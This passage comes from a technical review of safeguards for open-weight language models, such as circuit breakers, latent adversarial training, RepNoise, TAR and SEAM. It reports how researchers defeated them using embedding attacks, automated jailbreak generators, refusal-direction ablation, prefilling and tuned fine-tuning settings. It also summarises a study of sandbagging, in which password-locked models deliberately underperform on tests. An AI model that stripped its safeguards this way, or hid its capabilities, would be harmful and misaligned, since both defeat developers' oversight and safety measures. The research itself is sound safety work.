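| Embedding | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

These gains can't come from fitting the training attacks, because circuit breakers were trained without any. R2D2, an older defence, trains against GCG. On Mistral it held GCG's success rate to 7.8%, lower than circuit breakers did, but PAIR still succeeded 59.9% of the time, far more often than against circuit breakers.

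The prefilling result fits the proposed mechanism especially well, because a harmful opening can trigger the rerouting instead of carrying the model past the point of refusal. In one example, activations turned away from their old directions while the model was still processing the prefilled words. Ordinary ability hardly declined, with scores on a conversation test falling from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. However, Llama-3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

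### A better search through the embeddings

A language model turns each input token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. An ordinary user can only supply vectors that belong to real tokens, but someone who has access to the weights can feed in any vectors and use gradients to search for ones that make a harmful reply likely.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (July 2024), Schwinn and Geisler doubted that circuit breakers had held such an attacker to a success rate of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. In other areas of machine learning, attacks that can change the input without limit should succeed every time, so a low rate suggests a faulty search. Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test on the two released models with the original team's code and judge, but replaced an optimiser that was very sensitive to its settings and started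 the search from meaningful text instead of a meaningless string. Success rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. When they also generated several replies during each search and counted a request as answered if any reply was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

The better search and the extra replies each account for roughly half of the increase. Counting the best of several replies favours the attacker, but this is reasonable because someone with the weights can generate as many replies as they like and keep the useful one. The judge doesn't seem to have inflated the result. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample by hand and found more harmful replies that the judge had missed than harmless ones it had wrongly flagged.

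The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. Because every model scored 100%, the test can't show whether circuit breakers increase the effort this attacker needs. The result does mean that the original figures measured the weakness of the search. In the earlier notation, researchers had reported a low estimate of R when R was at its maximum.

Zou and colleagues had already described embedding attacks as an unrealistically strong threat model. Schwinn and Geisler agree for proprietary models, whose users can only send text, and regard the attack as relevant mainly to open-weight models. The objection is weak for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can run the attack.

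### Prompts aimed at the defence

Resistance to adversarial prompts lasted longer. In October 2024, Kumar, Liao and colleagues tested circuit breakers with AmpleGCG-Plus, a language model they had trained to write nonsense suffixes for harmful requests. Given 200 attempts per request, it broke an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat on 95% of their 100 test requests and a version with circuit breakers on none. When they extended the test to all 520 requests in AdvBench, it broke the version with circuit breakers on ten.

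This is strong evidence that rerouting improved more than its own score. But the generator was trained on attacks against the undefended model, and Kumar and colleagues didn't adapt it to the defence. They suspect the ten failures occurred because the unfamiliar strings produced activations that the circuit breaker set didn't cover.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, from February 2025, replaced the objective of GCG, which normally searches for a prompt that makes the model begin with a fixed, agreeable phrase. That objective works poorly against circuit breakers because a model can begin agreeably and break down soon afterwards. The new attack samples the model's replies during the search, has a judge rate them, and rewards prompts that lead to harmful ones. On Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the success rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the search began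 from harmful replies that the undefended model had given, measured on the subset of requests for which such replies existed.

The same change of goal raised the attack success rate on the undefended Llama-3 from 35% to 73%, so circuit breakers still made a large difference. Some of the successful attacks on the defended model may also have produced replies of little use, because the model often stuttered late in its replies. A judge that returns only yes or no can miss this.

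By October 2025, circuit breakers had lost their remaining resistance to prompts, at least against an attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, with the target's responses as feedback, and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They class circuit breakers among defences trained on known attacks, which isn't quite accurate because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text. But any fixed collection of examples can leave similar gaps. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it searches for damaging changes throughout training, and only against the kinds of change it searches for.

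### Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does search in this way, but inside the model. It applies the formula for adversarial training of image classifiers to activations:

minimise over θ the average of [ max of loss(safe reply | h + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each harmful prompt, an inner search looks for the small change δ to the activations h that makes a safe reply least likely. Training then updates the weights θ so that the model gives the safe reply despite the change. In the targeted form, the search pushes the model towards a particular bad reply. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), for example, perturbs activations until a model tends to agree with an undesirable statement about its personality, and trains it to disagree anyway.

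LAT and rerouting both work on activations, but only LAT's loss depends on how the model behaves. Rerouting rewards moving activations a certain distance from those of the original model, whatever behaviour results. LAT attacks the activations and trains on what the model then does, without setting a target for where they should be. Its loss therefore comes closer to measuring harm, provided the inner search is good enough to find the damaging changes.

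Training also excludes changes larger than the limit ε. For example, if harmful prompts lie 4 units along the refusal direction and ε is 1, training never includes a change large enough to remove the whole component. This could help explain why LAT held up much better against GCG than against ablation in Yu and colleagues' tests. A larger ε would cover ablation, but it would also train the model to refuse under changes so large that they may erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

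In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) retrained LAT and circuit breakers on four models as baselines for their own steering method, following the original procedures and datasets. LAT reached higher peak safety than their method on three of the models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, it was about as safe but damaged other abilities more. Circuit breakers generally did worst overall, because they reduced the fluency of replies to nearly zero on every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

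Assogba and colleagues measured this loss of fluency on replies to harmful requests. Rerouting is partly meant to make those replies incoherent, and the result doesn't imply that answers to ordinary questions suffered as much. But these models could refuse fluently before the training, so on plain harmful requests the training seems to have replaced clear refusals with gibberish. Zou and colleagues had added refusals to the retain set to prevent this on Llama-3, but that method apparently doesn't work on every model.

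LAT is still in use. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient version that doesn't adversarially train all of a model's parameters.

### Editing a rerouted model's activations

Attackers with the weights can also edit activations while the model runs. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) introduces the SOM attack and tests it on models including a circuit-breaker version of Mistral-7B. Removing the usual single direction made that model answer 5.03% of 159 harmful requests. Removing five directions, chosen by an automated search, raised that to 25.79%. Two prompt attacks, one of them GCG, succeeded on less than 2%.

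The reversal is only partial. The same attack succeeded 59% to 96% of the time on seven models with ordinary safety training. Removing more than five directions from the circuit-breaker model made the attack less successful. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the undefended Mistral answered 57.8% of harmful requests without any attack, so the defended model was still much safer under this attack than the original model was without one.

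Piras and colleagues found that removing several directions moves activations on harmful prompts towards those on harmless prompts. If rerouting depends on recognising harmful activations, this shift may keep some prompts from triggering it. The result doesn't settle whether attackers generally need several directions, which the studies in Young's review dispute.

The clearest evidence of what happens to an ability after rerouting comes from *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026). The paper studies sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The researchers trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the correct answers without the password by editing the models' activations.

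Their edit, called grafting, resembles ablation, but it sets an activation's position along a direction v to t, the average position when the model has the password, instead of to zero:

h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

In one small model, activations along v were about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy jumped only once the edit moved them a little past the midpoint between these values. Ablation moves them only to zero, short of that threshold, which is why it often failed where grafting worked. Across eleven locked models, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy that the lock had removed.

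Le and colleagues then applied representation rerouting on top of the lock, and the same edit stopped working. It recovered −11% of the lost accuracy, meaning that the model did slightly worse than before the edit. Ablation and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, however. With the password, its accuracy was within 0.04 of its normal level, and removing the rerouting adapter brought back the plain lock, which grafting could open.

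One of the failed attempts shows a problem with using representation distance as a depth metric. The researchers fitted a map that moved the locked model's activations almost exactly to their unlocked positions, with an error of only 0.01 along the direction that controlled the lock, but it recovered no accuracy. They explain that rerouting acts again on every pass through the network, so later layers undo a fixed edit made earlier. Distance was a poor guide to capability because activations can be close to those of a capable model while the ability remains inaccessible, and the ability can also survive when they are far away.

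These models were hiding answers to test questions, and circuit breakers for harmful requests might behave differently. The result also varied between models. On a circuit-breaker model released by another team, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when measured only by which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35%, counting only coherent, correct answers. Le and colleagues claim only that rerouting defeats the fixed edits they tried, and note that embedding attacks tailored to each input break circuit breakers.

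### Which part of the gain was real

Circuit breakers made models harder to attack in ways that their training target didn't specify. Nonsense strings that succeeded on 95% of requests to an undefended model succeeded on almost none to a defended one, and the defended Llama-3 was still much harder to break with the adapted GCG attack. Merely turning a model's activations to a new angle would not have produced this improvement. Rerouting's share of the improvement is less certain. Zou and colleagues compared their models mainly with the originals and with R2D2, so extra training on harmful text may explain part of the gain. Their classifiers also came close to matching the gain.

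Later attacks disproved the claim that the method resists the strongest attackers. Researchers reached 100% attack success through embeddings within two months of the method's publication and through prompts the following year, both times by improving the search without changing the defended model. The defence is still useful to a company that hosts its model, because it forces attackers into long searches and the company can limit or monitor repeated attempts. It delays attackers much less on an open-weight model, because they can search offline, and the password experiments suggest that the model may still have the ability despite the rerouting.

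## Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning easily removes circuit breakers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran five fine-tuning attacks on a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, using 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The average attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 84.8%. The rate rose from 14.7% to 72.5% on the same model with only its ordinary refusal training.

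Five other defences treat fine-tuning as the main threat. Each trains on a quantity that its designers expect a fine-tuning attack to depend on:

| Defence | What training raises or lowers | What the designers expect |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | How closely activations on harmful text resemble random noise | Fine-tuning has little left to rebuild harmful answers from |
| Vaccine | The loss on refusals after a worst-case shift in activations | Refusal survives the drift that fine-tuning causes |
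| Booster | How much one simulated harmful step lowers the loss on harmful text | Harmful examples change the model more slowly |
| TAR | A loss computed after up to 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning | Longer attacks fail too |
| SEAM | The angle between the gradients on harmful and harmless text | Harmful fine-tuning ruins the model |

### Turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training mostly steers around harmful representations and leaves them in place, so fine-tuning can quickly bring them back. RepNoise tries to remove them with the loss

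L = (loss on harmless text) + α · N − β · (loss on harmful text)

where N is the distance, at every layer, between activations on harmful text and samples of Gaussian noise. The first term preserves ordinary ability and the last makes harmful text less likely.

The case for N comes from information theory. No layer can hold more information about a prompt than the layers before it pass on, so if the activations held none, the model couldn't write an answer to that prompt. But N tests a weaker condition, because it compares a collection of activations with a collection of noise samples. Activations could be distributed like noise while each prompt keeps its own position among them, just as an encrypted message looks like noise but can still be read by anyone with the key.

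Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning the model on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a large public dataset. A classifier then scored the model's replies for harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | 1,000 examples, lower learning rate | 10,000 examples, lower rate | 1,000 examples, higher rate | 10,000 examples, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
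| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without N | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The lower learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the higher was 8 × 10⁻⁵. The version without N failed against every attack except the weakest, so in these tests the internal term produced nearly all the protection. RepNoise also kept harm at 0.14 or less when the attacker used categories of harm that were not in the defence's training data. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU accuracy falling from 46% to 45%.

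Rosati and colleagues credit the result to "depth", meaning that RepNoise removes information about harm at all layers. As evidence, they showed that linear classifiers trained to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones did worse on RepNoise's activations than on the original model's. They also repeated RepNoise training with some layers frozen. With the first ten layers frozen, even the weakest reported attack raised harm to 0.73, so the defence failed completely. With layers 10 to 20 frozen, harm was 0.13 after 1,000 examples and 0.55 after 10,000. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made little difference.

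The freezing experiment shows that RepNoise has to change the early and middle layers to work. It doesn't show that the changes remove information, since a defence that scrambled the information would also need to alter those layers. It also looks odd that freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-example attack reach 0.67, when freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last one, held it to 0.13. Chance may therefore have had a large effect on individual scores.

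The designers also reported that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, as could a modest change of dataset. Training on harmful questions gave no protection against an attacker who fine-tuned the model to write toxic text.

### Resisting a small harmful change

Huang and colleagues proposed Vaccine and Booster. Each method simulates a small part of the damage that fine-tuning does, Vaccine in the activations and Booster in the weights.

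In *Vaccine* (2024), the quantity of interest is embedding drift, the distance that activations on safety examples move during fine-tuning. For each safety example, Vaccine computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations and shifts them by

δ = ρ · g / ‖g‖

This is, to a first approximation, the most damaging shift of length ρ. Training then lowers the loss with the shift in place, much as latent adversarial training does. In one experiment, drift in an ordinary model began to grow at about the 1,000th fine-tuning step, roughly when its loss on safety examples began to rise. Both stayed lower with Vaccine. The paper takes this as evidence that drift causes the loss of safety. But drift and loss rising together is weak evidence of cause, because fine-tuning could produce each separately.

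Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the resulting drop in h, the loss on harmful text. The penalty is h(θ) − h(θ′), where θ is the current weights and θ′ is the weights after the step. If the step cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.2, the penalty would be 0.8.

Real attacks take hundreds of steps, and neither loss accounts for what happens after the first small change. In a test in *Booster* (2024), as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 500 to 2,500, the share of harmful replies rose from 27.7% to 75.7% with Vaccine, from 12.2% to 71.8% with Booster, and from 6.0% to 68.7% with both. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which also combines them, argues that they should complement each other because Vaccine acts on representations and Booster on how weights respond to a harmful gradient. The Booster figures suggest that combining them helps, but only slightly.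 A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise describes diminishing returns from perturbation methods as the share of harmful data grows.

The two methods can still help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company can limit how much harmful data gets through and these defences work best against small amounts. The publisher of an open-weight model can't limit how much harmful data others use to fine-tune it.

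### TAR's two loops

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) runs a longer attack during training. Tamirisa and colleagues built one version to protect refusals and another to stop a model from relearning hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Most of their tests concern hazardous knowledge.

For that version, they first install a simple safeguard that pushes the activations for each token of hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. On Llama-3-8B this cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back to an average of 61.6%.

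TAR then strengthens it with two nested loops. The inner loop simulates attacks, and the outer loop updates the model that the developer will release.

1. Start from the current weights θ and set aside a batch of hazardous text that the simulated attack won't use.
2. Pick one of the training attacks and apply it to a temporary copy of the model for up to 64 fine-tuning steps.
3. At intervals during the attack, compute the tamper-resistance loss of the copy on the reserved batch. Average the gradients of these losses to get g₁.
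4. Compute the retain loss of the unattacked model on a batch of ordinary text, with its gradient g₂.
5. Discard the copy and update the original weights: θ ← θ − η · (λ₁ · g₁ + λ₂ · g₂), where η is the learning rate.
6. Repeat, for a total of 750 rounds.

Written as a single objective, the procedure is

minimise over θ: λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where the average runs over the training attacks. The retain loss is

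L_retain(θ) = (next-token loss on ordinary text) + ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the model's residual stream on that text, and h₀ is its value before the two loops began. For hazardous biology, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1.

Two shortcuts make this computationally feasible. The weights after 4, 8 or 12 steps of an attack are also the result of a shorter attack, so one 64-step run supplies many attacked copies. TAR also applies the gradient computed on an attacked copy directly to the original weights, as ART does, because an exact gradient would have to account for every step of the attack.

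### Why the choice of loss matters

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. The attacker lowers the cross-entropy on hazardous text, so the defender trains the model to keep it high after a simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few simulated steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so an attacker who kept training would recover the knowledge.

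Averaging the attacker's loss over checkpoints makes this shortcut possible. If the loss at four checkpoints is 30, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 9. A defence that keeps the loss at 8 at every checkpoint is better, but its average is lower.

TAR therefore uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = − Σ p · log p

Training raises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, pushing them towards random guessing. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so this entropy can't exceed log 128,256, or about 11.76, and one extreme checkpoint can't make up for several poor ones. By the end of training with entropy, the attacker's loss stayed high at every simulated step. The ceiling may not fully explain this result, because the cross-entropy loss in the comparison also had a cap.

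The gain also held against attacks much longer than the 64 steps simulated in training. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, whereas a model protected by LLMU, an older unlearning method, lost its protection in fewer than 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations gave longer protection. These experiments left open how well TAR would work if an attacker changed settings other than the number of steps.

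For refusals, TAR uses the preference-based loss described earlier, and the results were much weaker. After the five fine-tuning attacks described above, the average success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the model with ordinary refusal training.

### What TAR's designers first claimed

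The first release of the paper reported tests with 28 attacks and resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Average accuracy on hazardous biology after the attacks was 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.9%.

The designers also showed that TAR's robustness depends heavily on which attacks are used in training. An earlier version failed against an attack that fine-tunes on both ordinary and hazardous text, which brought accuracy back to 58.7%. Adding a short form of this attack to training reduced that figure to 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks in this comparison also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. The patched attack made up only two of the 26, which accounts for about 2 of those 9.7 points, so the patch must also have helped against other attacks, as one would hope from a broad defence.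 But the earlier version had done well against its own training attacks and still failed against a slightly different one, and the designers learned of this weakness only because they tested that attack.

### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with SEAM. They accept that an attacker can keep training and try to make the result worthless. SEAM's loss is

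L = − log(loss on harmful replies) + α · (loss on refusals) + β · cos(g_harm, g_benign)

The last term is the cosine between the gradients on harmful and harmless text, which falls as they turn in opposite directions. If the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the harmless one is (−0.8, 0.6), the cosine is −0.8. An attacker who moves the weights by (−0.1, 0) to lower the harmful loss then raises the harmless loss by about 0.08. Over many such steps, the model's general ability should collapse. Training on this cosine directly would require second derivatives, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

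In one test on Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other categories in the same dataset. The table gives a harmfulness score in percent and average accuracy on four standard benchmarks. The SEAM model's average accuracy was 50.9% before the attack.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harm, undefended | Harm, SEAM | Accuracy, SEAM |
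|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harm exceeds 10% while accuracy exceeds 30%. By that rule, the gentlest attack narrowly succeeded, though it produced much less harm than it did on the undefended model. The second-gentlest attack preserved most of the model's ability but produced almost no harm. Accuracy then fell as the learning rate rose, and at the highest rate it was close to chance on some of the benchmarks. When the researchers removed the cosine term, general ability survived the attacks, so the term does cause the intended collapse.

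The opposition between gradients is measured at one setting of the weights, and it may weaken as fine-tuning changes them. An attacker can also mix in harmless text to preserve the model's general ability. Wang and colleagues found that SEAM worked well against such mixtures. With 20% harmful data, harm was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. But in the comparison described earlier, Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM barely lowered the success rate of fine-tuning on a similar mixture. The two studies differed in base model, defence training data and attack length, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Still, a developer couldn't rely on SEAM's original figures for a new model.

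### Repeating the tests with ordinary changes

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the designers' tests on the released RepNoise and TAR models. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences are meant to resist, and changed details that any attacker might change without much thought.

| Change to the test | Defence | Outcome |
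|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the fine-tuning data and repeat with five random seeds | RepNoise | At the two higher learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model |
| Repeat with five random seeds | TAR | Best run above 60% on hazardous biology in all three attacks, where the original paper reported about 25%, 45% and 25% |
| Use a standard training library | RepNoise | As vulnerable as the undefended model, and more consistently so |
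| Raise the learning rate more gradually, then lower it | TAR | Most of the lost accuracy returned every time |
| Fine-tune on harmless data only | RepNoise | 100 examples restored much of the harmful behaviour |
| Fine-tune only on data that TAR was meant to retain | TAR | Much of the hazardous knowledge returned |
| Put the questions in the model's usual chat format, with no fine-tuning | TAR, first release | Accuracy above 45%, up from about 25% |

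The seed results are the simplest to interpret. RepNoise's test code presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time, so its designers saw only one outcome from a wide range. Their published scores fell within that range, and Qi and colleagues could reproduce them exactly by turning off shuffling. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the model that works best for them, so R, as defined earlier, depends on the worst outcome for the defender rather than the single draw that was published.

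Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. During the first few steps of fine-tuning, the gradients became extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect the resulting updates were big enough to break the model, after which further training couldn't recover much. A warm-up, which starts with a tiny learning rate and gradually raises it, avoids the jump. When they lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and let the learning rate decline afterwards, the loss fell smoothly to nearly zero.

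This looks like the language-model counterpart of obfuscated gradients. TAR's loss rewards any change that makes the simulated attack fail, including one that makes the attacker's optimiser diverge. None of the training attacks used a warm-up, so training didn't penalise defences that a warm-up would defeat. The entropy loss had prevented one shortcut, in which only the first steps of an attack failed, but apparently not this one.

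The tests with harmless data imply that RepNoise left most or all of the knowledge needed for harmful answers in the model's weights. If it had erased that knowledge, 100 harmless examples could not have restored it. The same reasoning applies to TAR, since its retain data shouldn't contain hazardous biology. RepNoise's designers had reported that it could withstand this kind of attack, including one that gives the model a new persona, so the two teams' findings directly conflict.

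Averaging also made TAR's original results look better. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported that TAR largely failed against attacks that trained a small adapter instead of all the weights. An attacker would naturally choose these attacks, but they were only 2 of the 28 and so barely changed the average.

### How the designers responded

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed two of the problems and traced both to mistakes. The ordinary text in TAR's retain data contained a good deal of biology that the model was supposed to lose. After Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained a new model, Qi and colleagues found that using the chat format no longer raised its accuracy.

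The second, more revealing mistake came from a software library that silently replaced the seeds the researchers chose. As a result, the tests used shuffling orders that the simulated attacks had already used in training. The designers had believed these were fresh attacks, but in this respect the tests repeated the training conditions. With the fault corrected, results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, as Qi and colleagues had found, but protection over the first 500 steps was consistent across seeds.

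In the conference version of the paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) accordingly claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. They report averages over several seeds for 500-step attacks, after which accuracy on hazardous biology is 35.2%. This claim is narrower and better supported. It only partly answers the criticism, because the revised set of attacks includes 30-step warm-ups but not the longer warm-up that worked reliably, and the headline figure is still an average.

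RepNoise's designers had already warned that stronger attacks could succeed and that harmless fine-tuning might undo the defence. The new results go further because the attacks used the original settings, with only the order of the data changed.

Qi and colleagues mainly object to claims that go beyond the tests, and they don't conclude that such defences are worthless. Some attack settings did work less well against TAR, and a defence may make attacks harder without stopping a determined attacker.

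### Attacks that need no training

All five defences aim at an attacker who updates the weights by gradient descent. Ablation and prefilling involve no training at all, so they are held-out attacks in the strictest sense. Kuo and colleagues tried both on SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with these success rates on BeaverTails:

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
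| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM offers little protection against ablation because its trap works only when someone follows the harmful gradient. Ablation edits the weights without following any gradient, so general ability does not collapse. MMLU accuracy was 63.0% before ablation and 61.5% after. SEAM's small advantage over the undefended model may come from its training on refusals.

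Prefilling had little effect on either defended model at this size, but Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening and didn't try to improve it. On a small Qwen model, the same opening raised SEAM's rate from 1% to 34%, and to 63% when combined with ablation.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from an ICML 2026 workshop, supports the finding for self-destructive defences. It tested Llama-3.2-1B with a safeguard of this type, along with Qwen3.5-9B and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into pretraining. Combining harmful system prompts with prefilling substantially increased harmful replies, as did ablating refusal. The study recommends testing open models at the level of prompts, representations and weights before release, since users who run a model themselves may not need to alter its weights.

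None of this contradicts TAR or SEAM, because both papers restrict their claims to fine-tuning, but it limits what a good score on their metrics can mean. If SEAM had made the safeguard deep in any general sense, removing one direction shouldn't have undone it.

### Whether damage explains TAR's resistance

Ablation's 26% success rate against TAR is harder to explain. TAR's training did not include ablation, yet it cut the attack's success rate by more than two-thirds. Ablation succeeded only 6% of the time against TAR, and 58% against SEAM, when it used a single setting chosen beforehand on other prompts instead of the best of 96. On its face, this is the kind of transfer to a different attack that would indicate real robustness.

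But TAR also damaged the model badly. In the same experiments, MMLU accuracy was 47.4% with TAR, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% with SEAM. Qi and colleagues found larger losses in the TAR model trained to forget hazardous biology. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often wrote nonsense when asked simple questions, such as what microbiology is. It also complied with general harmful requests more often than the original model did. A model in that condition could resist ablation simply because it can no longer produce a coherent harmful answer.

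Several results fit this explanation. On a measure of wording shared with reference answers, the undefended model's score for ordinary instructions rose from 31.6 to 34.5 after ablation, while TAR's fell from 28.9 to 21.6, so the attack seems to have made an already weakened model worse. The choice of judge also matters. In the separate comparison covered earlier, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and reported 83.0% success for ablation against TAR, while the undefended model's rate rose only from 85% to 99%. Judges may disagree most about replies that go along with a request but make little sense, and a damaged model would give many of these. Differences in TAR's training between the two experiments could also have contributed.

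Other evidence suggests that damage doesn't fully explain the low rate of harmful replies. An undefended Llama with only one billion parameters still answered 68% of the harmful prompts after ablation, so low general ability doesn't prevent harmful replies by itself. TAR cut the same model's rate to 16%. TAR's MMLU score also hardly changed under ablation, from 47.4% to 48.4%, so the attacked model could still answer many exam questions even if its longer replies had become worse.

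In the tests on hazardous biology, Tamirisa and colleagues also obtained much of TAR's resistance to fine-tuning while preserving more general knowledge. When they weighted the tamper-resistance loss at 1 instead of 4, accuracy on unrelated subjects was 62.5%, compared with 67.3% originally, and accuracy on hazardous biology after the attacks averaged 39.9%. The higher weight lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by another 4.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by another 7.8 points. These tests measured multiple-choice accuracy after fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence of how well a TAR model can write after ablation.

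Kuo and colleagues' own explanation is that TAR makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart inside the model. In their plots of activations after ablation, TAR showed the clearest separation and the undefended model the least. INSEP instead trains for low separability, and it resisted ablation even better than TAR. The two teams measured different things, one at the end of the prompt and the other after the model had written 128 tokens, so both could be right. But separation can't serve as a general sign of depth if a high value counts as good in one paper and a low value in the other.

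TAR's resistance to ablation also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-1B, ablation succeeded 76% of the time with TAR and 93% without, a far smaller gap than on either Llama model. To find out how much of the Llama result comes from damage to the model, researchers could take the same base model, degrade it to about 47% on MMLU without using TAR's loss, and then ablate it. If harmful replies became as rare as with TAR, TAR's apparent robustness would be a by-product of that damage. The comparison would be much more informative if researchers rated how coherent and specific the replies are instead of giving each a yes-or-no verdict.

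## Slowing fine-tuning by reshaping the loss surface

TAR simulates particular attacks and trains the model to withstand them. Other defences raise the curvature of the loss, which should slow gradient descent whatever data the attacker uses for fine-tuning.

### How curvature limits the learning rate

Gradient descent lowers a loss f by repeatedly moving the weights θ against the gradient:

θ ← θ − η · ∇f(θ)

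where η is the learning rate. The gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. The smoothness constant L limits how fast that slope can change, because for any two settings of the weights

‖∇f(θ₁) − ∇f(θ₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

When L is small, the slope changes little even over a long step, but when L is large, it can change enough that the step overshoots. On a bowl-shaped loss, learning rates up to 1/L steadily reduce the loss, rates between 1/L and 2/L can make the weights swing from side to side, and higher rates can make the loss grow without limit.

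For example, the function f(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²) has L = 100. At a learning rate of 1/100, one step brings x to zero, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. If the 100 is replaced with 10,000 and the learning rate is lowered to 1/10,000, y takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The steep direction limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the flat one.

The Hessian describes curvature when there are many weights. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. In the example, the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 100 and 1. Raising the largest singular value far enough also raises L.

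Rosati and colleagues rely on two textbook bounds on the number of steps. Let D be the distance to a solution and ε the required precision. Plain gradient descent can reduce the gradient's length to ε within (L · D/ε)² steps. On a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the fastest method of this type can bring the loss within ε of its minimum in about √(2L · D²/ε) steps. A hundredfold increase in L multiplies the first bound by 10,000 and the second by 10.

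But both bounds are upper limits on the number of steps needed, so training may finish much sooner. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to a related training target, the Hessian's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) had proposed controlling this ratio during pretraining to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and analyzed the approach for linear models.

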